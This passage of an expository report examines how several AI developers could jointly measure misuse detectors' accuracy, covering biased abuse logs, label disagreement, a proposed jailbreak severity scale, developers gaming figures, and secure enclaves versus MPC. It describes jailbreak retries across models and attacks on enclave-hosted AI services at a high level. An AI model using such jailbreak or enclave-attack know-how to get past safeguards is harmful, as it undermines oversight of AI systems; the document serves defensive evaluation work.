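MPC computes correctly on whatever the developers enter, so the joint figure can be misleading even if every log stays secret. If the logs omit many harmful requests, or the developers disagree about which requests are harmful, joint recall will be as wrong as if they had pooled their data in one spreadsheet.

### Harmful requests that never reach the log

An abuse log mostly contains requests that some filter has already caught. Suppose users send a developer 1,000 harmful requests. An older filter catches 600, and reviewers label these as harmful in the log. The developer then tests a new detector, which flags 570 of the 600. The new detector would flag only 100 of the 400 requests that the older filter missed, but the developer can't test it on those.

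| Harmful requests | Number | Flagged by the detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Not in the log | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |

The developer sees only the first row, so it reports a recall of 95% when the true figure is 67%. This is selection bias, and it arises because a request that one filter catches is often easy for another to catch too. If the detector itself is the only filter that fills the log, its recall on the log is 100%, however many harmful requests it misses.

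If s is the share of harmful requests that reach the log, then

true recall = s × (recall in the log) + (1 − s) × (recall outside the log)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 25% = 67%. Most developers would not know s. Even one that did, but knew nothing about the missing requests, could conclude only that true recall was between 57% (if the detector flagged none of them) and 97% (if it flagged all of them).

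The false-positive rate can also be wrong, and it is usually too high. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 harmless requests, a rate of 1%. If the log contains only the 1,500 harmless requests that a filter marked as suspicious, and the detector flags 900 of those, the rate measured on the log is 60%.

Adding developers does not help if all their logs have the same gap. With 600 logged requests, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 93% to 97%. Combining six such logs would narrow it to between 94.3% and 95.7%, but the true figure would still be 67%. A random sample of all traffic that included 100 harmful requests would give a much wider interval, typically around 58% to 76%, but it would usually contain the true figure.

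To build such a sample, people would have to read and label perhaps 100,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless private messages. For customers with zero data retention, the developer has nothing to sample. Some researchers send their own test prompts to live systems instead, but Faulkner and colleagues point out that this measures the detector on those prompts, not on users' real requests.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody may read the requests

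CorrectGuard, which Faulkner and colleagues published in October 2026, is an attempt to get around this problem. It uses a second model, called a correctness model, to estimate the probability that the detector's decision is right:

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

Here x is the request, ŷ is the detector's decision and y is the true label. The correctness model learns from labeled public data, so nobody has to read the private requests.

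The researchers used 13 public datasets with about 46,500 records. Some contain only attacks, one contains only harmless questions, and others contain both. To imitate a service whose traffic differs from the training data, they trained or prompted each correctness model with examples from 12 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for every dataset and averaged the results.

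A correctness model is useful only if it does better than assuming the detector is always right. That assumption is correct as often as the detector is, which was 58% of the time for Granite Guardian, 68% for Qwen3Guard and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard. These detectors flagged few harmless inputs but missed roughly half of the harmful ones.

The researchers compared several kinds of correctness model. The most accurate was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted with instructions and ten labeled examples. They also fine-tuned smaller open-weight models and trained a very small neural network on embeddings of the text.

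Some services do not allow even a machine to read the requests. Embeddings are not safe enough for these services, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the text from them. The researchers instead trained the small network on BinaryShield's noisy binary fingerprints. The table shows how often the best model of each kind judged the detector's decisions correctly.

| Detector | Assuming it is always right | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Embeddings | Fingerprints |
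|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 improved on the simple assumption for all three detectors, and its best versions found between 61% and 72% of the detectors' mistakes. Fingerprints slightly improved the estimates for two detectors but made them slightly worse for Qwen3Guard, and they revealed only 14% to 29% of the mistakes. Faulkner and colleagues suggest that reducing each number in an embedding to a single bit may remove the subtle cues that a detector has made an error.

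Even the better models would not provide a reliable accuracy figure. Averaging the correctness model's probabilities gives a good estimate of a detector's accuracy only if those probabilities are right on average. The best of the models that produced probabilities was off by about 21 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The researchers conclude that CorrectGuard is "less useful as an accurate estimator of aggregate guardrail accuracy".

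Real traffic would probably make this worse, because most of it is harmless. Suppose a detector makes 6,000 wrong decisions in 100,000. A correctness model finds 62% of them, about what GPT-5.4 achieved with gpt-oss-safeguard, but also flags 8% of the 94,000 right decisions as wrong. It would report 3,720 + 7,520 = 11,240 mistakes, nearly twice the true number. In the tests with Granite Guardian, the best GPT-5.4 version improved results on all but two datasets, one of which consisted of harmless questions.

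CorrectGuard is better at ranking decisions from most to least trustworthy. If a developer accepted decisions in that order until 10% of those accepted were wrong, it could keep 24% to 36% of all decisions, depending on the detector. With fingerprints, it could keep 14% for gpt-oss-safeguard and less than 2% for the other two. The ranking could help a developer choose which decisions to check more closely, but those requests would be another selected sample, and recall on them could be just as misleading.

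### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Even with a complete log, someone has to decide which requests are harmful, and developers have different policies. Anthropic describes four categories of cybersecurity request for its Fable 5 model:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as breaking into a system to test its security
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
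- benign use, such as debugging

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation. It expects to block these requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to only people it can trust. A developer that already verifies security professionals might label such a request harmless when one of them sends it. Two developers could therefore give identical texts different labels without either making a mistake.

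Suppose a log contains 100 clearly harmful requests, 50 dual-use requests and 850 harmless ones. The detector flags 90, 20 and 17 of them, respectively.

| Policy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use counts as harmful | 110 / 150 = 73% | 17 / 850 = 2.0% |
| Dual use counts as harmless | 90 / 100 = 90% | 37 / 900 = 4.1% |

If two developers had identical logs but followed different policies, their joint recall would be 200 / 250, or 80%, which is not the detector's recall under either policy.

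A developer's decision to block a request is not a reliable label either. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some benign and low-risk requests so that they are more likely to stop dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If a developer recorded every blocked request as harmful, it would count these false alarms as correct detections.

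The developers could use one automatic labeler for all their requests, but it would make mistakes too. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses a language model to judge whether other models' responses break its rules. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, this judge had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%.

Errors that large could badly distort a measurement when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a labeler calls 17.1% of harmful requests harmless and 29.7% of harmless ones harmful. Given 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, it would label 829 + 2,673 = 3,502 as harmful, and about three-quarters of those labels would be wrong. A detector with a true recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would flag only about 800 of the 3,502, so its recall would appear to be 23%. This assumes the labeler and the detector make unrelated mistakes.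 If they tended to miss the same harmful requests, recall could look too high instead.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The industry has begun to develop a common measure of one kind of misuse. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system grades each jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

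Anthropic had published an early draft of its own scale in July, which shows in more detail how such a rating can work. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
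- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

A common severity scale could help developers agree on which jailbreaks are serious enough to measure separately. A detector that catches nearly all critical jailbreaks but misses many minor ones may be more useful than one with the same overall recall that misses many critical ones.

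However, the scale rates techniques rather than individual requests. Someone who plainly asks for ransomware makes a harmful request without using a jailbreak. It also doesn't show whether a user has permission to test a company's network. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a standard way to discuss severity so they can decide what to deal with first, which is a different purpose from labeling logs.

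Ratings can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Developers that rated their logs at different times could therefore disagree even if they followed the same rules.

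### Pooling or averaging

Developers that agree on every label still have to decide how much each log should count. Suppose the detector flags 900 of 1,000 harmful requests at firm A and 50 of 100 at firm B. Pooling the counts gives a recall of 950 / 1,100, or 86.4%. Averaging the two firms' recalls gives (90% + 50%) / 2, or 70%.

Both calculations are correct. The pooled figure is the chance that the detector flags a harmful request picked at random from the two logs. The average is more useful to someone who wants to know how well the detector works at a typical firm, such as a developer considering adopting it. But the average is less precise, because half of its weight comes from firm B's 100 requests. Chance alone could move it by about 5 percentage points either way, compared with 2 points for the pooled figure.

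Pooling can also hide an improvement. Suppose the firms measure again a year later. The detector has become slightly better at both, but firm B now has far more harmful requests.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Pooled | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 86.4% | 70% |
| Second year | 184 of 200 (92%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 60.3% | 73% |

Pooled recall falls by 26 points even though recall rises at both firms, an example of Simpson's paradox. If the firms used MPC to reveal only the pooled figure, they might conclude that the detector had become much worse.

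The size of a log depends on how long the developer keeps its records and how much of its traffic it reviews, as well as on the amount of misuse. If Anthropic and Google both entered everything they had, Anthropic's flagged chats could cover about 13 times as long a period as Google's prompts. A developer that reviews more of its traffic would also count for more in the joint figure.

The same problem arises across different kinds of harm. Suppose the detector flags 950 of 990 requests for help with fraud but only 2 of 10 about biological weapons. Overall recall is 95.2%, even though the detector misses most of the biological weapons requests, which is the failure that matters most. The developers could report each category separately, but ten requests are too few for a reliable figure, and recall for biological weapons could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

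Faulkner and colleagues chose averaging for CorrectGuard, so each of their 13 datasets counts equally, although the smallest has 400 records and the largest have 6,000. This stops the large datasets from dominating the result, but one record in the smallest dataset counts 15 times as much as one in the largest.

### Repeated requests

Many people may copy the same jailbreak from an online forum, and each copy can become a separate entry in the logs. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 different harmful requests and the detector flags 800 of them, a recall of 80%. Users then send one of those requests another 1,000 times. Recall rises to 90% (1,800 of 2,000) if the detector flags that request, and falls to 40% (800 of 2,000) if it doesn't.

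Counting every copy of a request is reasonable if the developers want to know what share of harmful traffic the detector stops, but counting each distinct request once is better if they want to know how many kinds of attack it detects. In either case, a thousand copies of one request provide little more evidence about the detector than a single copy, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

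A person can also send slightly different versions of a request until one works. If the detector flags nine versions and misses the tenth, its recall is 90%, but the person still gets what they wanted. The nine flagged versions are more likely to reach the log than the one it missed.

These attempts may involve several companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably, and argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker refused by one model can try the others, and may leave nearly identical requests in several companies' logs. PSI can find exact copies across these logs, but reworded requests are much harder to match.

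### False and selective inputs

A developer could also make the figure wrong on purpose, just by leaving out some requests. If the detector flagged 900 of a developer's 1,000 harmful requests, omitting 50 of the 100 misses would raise the detector's measured recall on that developer's log from 90% to 94.7%. The developer might have a plausible excuse, such as doubtful labels or confidential material in the requests.

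Developers have reason to want a high figure, since a low one could worry customers and attract regulators. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cybersecurity, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. A company that has seen this happen may hesitate to record its detector's failures.

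Some participants could want a low figure instead. A firm that sells a competing detector might contribute mostly unusual requests that the shared detector is likely to miss. Keeping the weights secret would at least prevent the firm from tailoring its requests to the detector's particular weaknesses, as Buchsbaum and colleagues note. If the weights are open, every participant can run the detector and see which requests it misses.

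A joint figure reduces the reward for cheating, because nobody publishes an individual score. If six firms each had 1,000 harmful requests and the detector had 90% recall at each, a firm that hid 50 of its misses would raise joint recall only to 90.8%. A firm has more reason to cheat if it supplies most of the requests or if its own detector is under test.

Developers can also distort the figure without entering false data, by training the detector on requests they know will be in the test. Buchsbaum and colleagues link this kind of gaming to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

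One possible remedy is to create a new random test for each model after its developer has submitted it. Another is to hold tests only on fixed dates and use each test once, as with the SAT, the American college admission exam. In 2017, 1.8 million students took the SAT with only seven versions of the test. AI developers receive enough new requests to build these tests, but somebody would have to label the requests each time.

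### Auditing a hidden test set

An auditor could check some of the inputs without seeing them all. In *TRUCE*, Rajore and colleagues propose several ways to do this. If the auditor can write the check as a program, the parties can run it under MPC or in a secure enclave and reveal only whether the dataset passed. This works for checks such as whether every entry has a label, but a program cannot easily decide whether a label is right.

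For checks that need a person, they suggest a random sample. The auditor picks entries by number, the owner hands over those entries, and the auditor inspects them. If a share q of the dataset is good, the chance that k randomly chosen entries are all good is about

qᵏ

With q = 0.95 and k = 100, this is 0.006, so a dataset that is less than 95% good would pass a check of 100 entries less than 1% of the time.

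A single bad entry among the 100 checked means failure, so a dataset that is 98% good would pass only 13% of the time. If careful reviewers disagree about a few requests in every hundred, an honest log would probably fail. The owner must also let the auditor read those 100 entries, which in an abuse log could include users' private messages.

This simple version assumes that the owner is honest. A dishonest owner could wait to hear which entries the auditor wants and then replace the bad ones. To prevent this, the owner can first send the auditor a cryptographic commitment to every entry, which hides the entry from the auditor and prevents the owner from changing it later. The owner then opens only the commitments that the auditor picks, revealing those entries.

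The dataset's owner could still show the auditor a good dataset and use a different one to test the model. Rajore and colleagues therefore propose that the owner give the same commitments to the auditor and the model's owner. During the test, the owner would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the test data match the commitments without revealing anything else. A secure enclave doesn't need this proof because it can open the commitments itself and use the data inside them.

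Rajore and colleagues describe these audits but report no tests of them, and acknowledge that an audit may miss problems in a dataset. Requests that were never logged are especially hard for an audit to detect, because the auditor can pick only from entries in the log. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, all 600 logged requests could pass inspection, and recall measured on the log would still be 95% instead of 67%.

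## How do secure enclaves and trusted third parties compare?

The audits that Rajore and colleagues propose and running a closed detector are both simpler in a secure enclave than under MPC, but developers have to trust the company that made the chip. Developers could instead give their logs to an independent body, which could check the labels as well as the counts but would see users' messages.

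### How an enclave works

The company that runs a computer can ordinarily read everything in its memory. It could also run a different program from the one its customer requested and return false results. An enclave protects against both, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. *Double Blind Evals* explains that the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and that the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.

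A calculation in an enclave usually goes like this:

1. One party starts the enclave, often on a cloud company's machine. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. The software loads in layers, from the firmware up to the application. Each layer calculates a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes, and the result is an attestation report.
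3. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. The report must also contain a random number that the party has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. If everything matches, the parties send their data over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. The enclave runs the agreed program, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Inside the enclave, the program works on readable data. Yao's two millionaires, for example, could upload their bank balances to a short program that compares them, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. The program needs no shares or garbled tables, which is why an enclave is much faster than MPC.

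Language models usually also need a GPU, which is separate from the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one way to extend the enclave's protection to the GPU. The enclave on the main processor encrypts the data again before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it only in its own private memory. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

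Attestation shows which program is running, but all the parties still need to see its source code to check what it does. They also need to know that the running program matches that code, because whoever compiles it could add a function that copies the data. One solution is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program and therefore the same hash.

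### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models, on secret prompts without seeing the model's weights.

One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit. According to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*, it exists so that AI companies are not the only ones certifying their own safeguards. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

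Evaluators want to keep such prompts secret because a company that sees them can train its model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Evaluators usually test a closed model over the internet, which requires sending the company their prompts, and few companies will share the model's weights instead.

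The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on one H100 GPU in Confidential Space, Google's service for running software in enclaves. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, collected both sides' code and data and ran only what both had approved. Whoever starts the enclave can turn it off but has no other special powers.

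The evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff judged them, so the enclave released much more than a single score.

Reviewing each other's code was difficult because the code that runs Gemini contains trade secrets. PySyft's developers have a method that lets each side black out sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave. But Gemini also relies on Google's own private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and knowingly accepted this. Attestation can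 show that the uninspected code is unchanged, but it cannot show that the code is harmless.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges two other weaknesses. Outsiders can read the source code of Confidential Space's operating system but cannot reproduce its builds, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation reports, so the evaluators in this pilot relied partly on the good faith of the company they were hiding their prompts from, even though Isaac and colleagues say that Google can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' material stays private.

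The technical report shows that Google and the evaluators could agree on a test and run it, but it does not include Gemini's safety scores. The researchers also did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model. Their figure of less than 5% comes from Nvidia, which makes the GPU.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined tried a similar method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal in which neither side used anything secret.

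| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluators | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, an old public model standing in for Anthropic's own | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model |
| Test data | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts on harmful topics |
| Model's code | The evaluator could see the whole architecture | AVERI could not inspect all of it |
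| Hardware | AMD processor and Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Intel processor and Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |

The evaluator's privacy was also limited, because Anthropic could read the code that the UK institute used to query the model (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the calculation. The computing was bound to be quick because the test used five questions and a very small model, but the Gemini pilot led to the same conclusion. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

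Participants in the 2024 trial also found the technical detail hard to follow. They wanted something like the lock icon that browsers show when a website's connection is secure. This matters because a company's lawyers and managers have to approve the arrangement, and most of them cannot interpret an attestation report.

### From one evaluator to several rivals

Both tests involved one model owner and one evaluator at a time, and each side contributed something different. In a joint measurement, several competitors would contribute the same kind of data, and all would have to approve the same code. If code review took weeks, each new participant could add to the delay.

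Abuse logs are also more sensitive than the AILuminate prompts, which MLCommons' suppliers wrote as test questions under non-disclosure agreements. If the prompts leaked, the benchmark would lose its value. An abuse log contains people's private messages, so a leak could harm users who never agreed to the test.

AVERI's staff could read the responses they had to judge, but no developer in a joint measurement would want a rival's staff to read its log. An enclave could calculate the joint confusion matrix from each developer's labels, but it would not make those labels more consistent.

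Renting enclaves from a major cloud company would also put some developers' logs on a competitor's hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three major cloud companies that offer enclaves, and all three participate in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. To avoid this problem, the developers would have to use another provider or their own machines.

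MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI on data from many institutions, is a closer comparison. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), it began running in August 2026 on Google's enclaves, which hide both the patients' data and the model's code. Like AI developers, hospitals hold records about real people, but they have less reason than developers to want each other's data.

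### The case for enclaves

Tests by Rajore and colleagues showed that enclaves add little to a language model's normal running time, so they are fast enough to run a detector on a large sample.

Secure enclaves can also hold large models. An 8-billion-parameter detector needs about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the H100 used in the Gemini pilot has 80 GB of memory. The largest AI models need many GPUs, and protecting the connections between them is still future work. Detectors are usually much smaller, because they must check every request without much delay.

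An enclave can keep more of the model secret than MPC, which usually reveals the architecture. The model's owner can hide parts of the code if the other side accepts the checks on what the hidden parts can do. An enclave also runs the same software as an ordinary computer, so the developers would not need to replace the detector's functions with approximations that might change its scores.

Companies already sell access to language models that run in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that lets customers verify which versions of the model and its instructions are running. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing something similar. Developers may also want enclaves for their own security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a report by the research organisation RAND strongly recommends them for protecting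 the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

### The case against enclaves

An enclave relies on the chip maker to keep its signing keys secret and to design the chip properly. The lowest layers of software are usually closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them and check what they do. *Double Blind Evals* argues that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, and that users can reasonably consider this unlikely. That argument holds only if the hardware has no serious flaws.

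Researchers have found such flaws. Trask and colleagues mention three kinds of attack on earlier enclaves:

- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes
- data sampling, which picks up traces of data that the processor leaves in its internal buffers
- fault injection, which makes the chip malfunction so that it reveals something or skips a check

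They say these discoveries helped manufacturers improve the technology, but they also warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about a model, since a larger system gives attackers more to observe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also raise the risk of physical attacks, such as extracting data from memory chips, and supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with hardware or software before it reaches the customer. Physical attacks are a particular concern if a cloud company competes with its customers, because it has physical access to the machines.

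Software can fail even if the hardware works. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent breaches at companies that run language models in enclaves. One was at Phala, where attackers broke into a monitoring system outside the enclave, and the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. Miller says the enclave should have stopped the attack if the company had used it properly.

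At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November 2026 by exploiting flaws in the company's own software and in an open-source program inside the enclave. Volunteers who review the company's code had warned in August about weak access controls on that program, but they missed the flaws the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a weakness in a third company's encryption. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

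The breaches show why publishing code is not enough. A joint measurement could run a much smaller program than a commercial AI service does and shut it down afterwards, which would give attackers less time and fewer ways in. But the program would still have to include the software that runs the detector, and such software is large and changes often.

A successful attack could also expose more than a breach of one computer under MPC, because an enclave decrypts everyone's data in one place.

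The uncertainty about cryptography also applies to enclaves. Current Intel and AMD chips sign their attestation reports using elliptic curves, which the recently discovered weaknesses may affect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who broke the signature method could forge these reports and trick the parties into sending their data to a fake enclave.

### Privacy for evaluators

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that research on testing AI models has concentrated on protecting the model's owner and neglected the evaluator. They define the problem using sets. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other party. For a model owner M and an evaluator E, there is a mutual privacy problem if

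P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need access to the model's weights, which the owner wants to protect. The owner may want proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which could mean monitoring the evaluator's secret prompts.

Evaluators have reason to hide their measures as well as their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a classifier's owner who knew the evaluator would measure only the true positive rate (recall) could raise it. For instance, a detector that flags every request has 100% recall but is useless.

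Some companies promise not to keep evaluators' prompts, but evaluators cannot easily verify this. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because companies take part voluntarily and can refuse their conditions. Bucknall and colleagues consider enclaves promising but criticise the 2024 trial for showing the evaluator the model's architecture.

Bucknall and colleagues also discuss two objections. One is that the public should be able to examine evaluators' work. They find this persuasive, but suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators without making the tests public. The other is that secrecy prevents useful cooperation. After an outside audit in 2023, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that companies could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more information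 and access, and that independence may be worth some duplicated work.

The Gemini pilot addresses part of their criticism, because Google could not see the prompts. In a joint measurement, every developer would have a test set to protect, like the evaluator. The developer that owned the detector would also have to protect the detector, like the model owner.

### A trusted body that receives the logs

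Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see everything in an evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased.

CANARIE, the Canadian research network, already pools its members' unencrypted network logs this way. Its members, however, do not compete as AI developers do.

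A trusted third party with access to all the logs could solve problems that neither MPC nor an enclave can solve on its own. Its staff could label every request according to one policy, recognise reworded copies of the same attack and question a developer whose log contained suspiciously few missed requests. They still could not find harmful requests that were never logged.

A trusted third party would see all the companies' logs, so one breach or dishonest employee could expose messages from several companies' users. The privacy and trade-secret obstacles to sharing readable logs would remain. Someone would also have to accept responsibility for keeping the data safe, which none of the organisers of the Danish sugar-beet auction wanted to do.

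It is unclear who would act as the trusted third party. AVERI may not want the role, since Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank that wants to encourage auditing through pilot projects more than to become an auditor itself. A government institute would have more authority, though users might object to a government receiving their messages. A body funded by the developers could come under pressure to report a flattering figure.

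Outsiders can also study a company's records without receiving them. In 2023 the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content online, ran a trial with the French video platform Dailymotion. According to Beers and Toner, Dailymotion put data about its video recommendations on a secure server and gave researchers fake data for writing their code. It then reviewed the code and allowed it to run on the real data. The researchers found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

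Because the researchers never saw the data, the trial did not need an extensive legal review. The data came from people's real use of a service, which makes it more like an abuse log than a set of benchmark prompts. But the trial used only Dailymotion's data, and Dailymotion could reject any question it disliked. Beers and Toner say future versions could prevent a company from deleting records to improve its results. Such deletion would also be a problem for a joint measurement.

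### The three methods compared

The table compares the methods for developers who want a joint figure. The figure could reveal something about their logs whichever method they choose. None of the uses in the last row involved abuse logs from several AI developers.

| | MPC | Secure enclave | Trusted third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom developers must trust | Usually enough of the other participants or servers not to collude | The chip maker, the cloud company and the people who review the code | The organisation, its staff and its security |
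| Cost | Very low for adding counts; about 12 seconds and 39 GB of traffic to run a 7-billion-parameter model on one short text | Close to normal computing time, plus code review and legal agreements | Normal computing time, plus legal agreements, secure storage and any manual labeling |
| What stays hidden | The logs and the weights, but usually not the model's architecture | The logs and the weights, and sometimes parts of the code | The logs, but only from the other developers |
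| Record of use | A crop-contract auction, pay and tax statistics, losses from cyberattacks and a test of a chest X-ray model | The Gemini pilot, tests of medical AI and commercial AI services | CANARIE's collection of network logs from 106 institutions |
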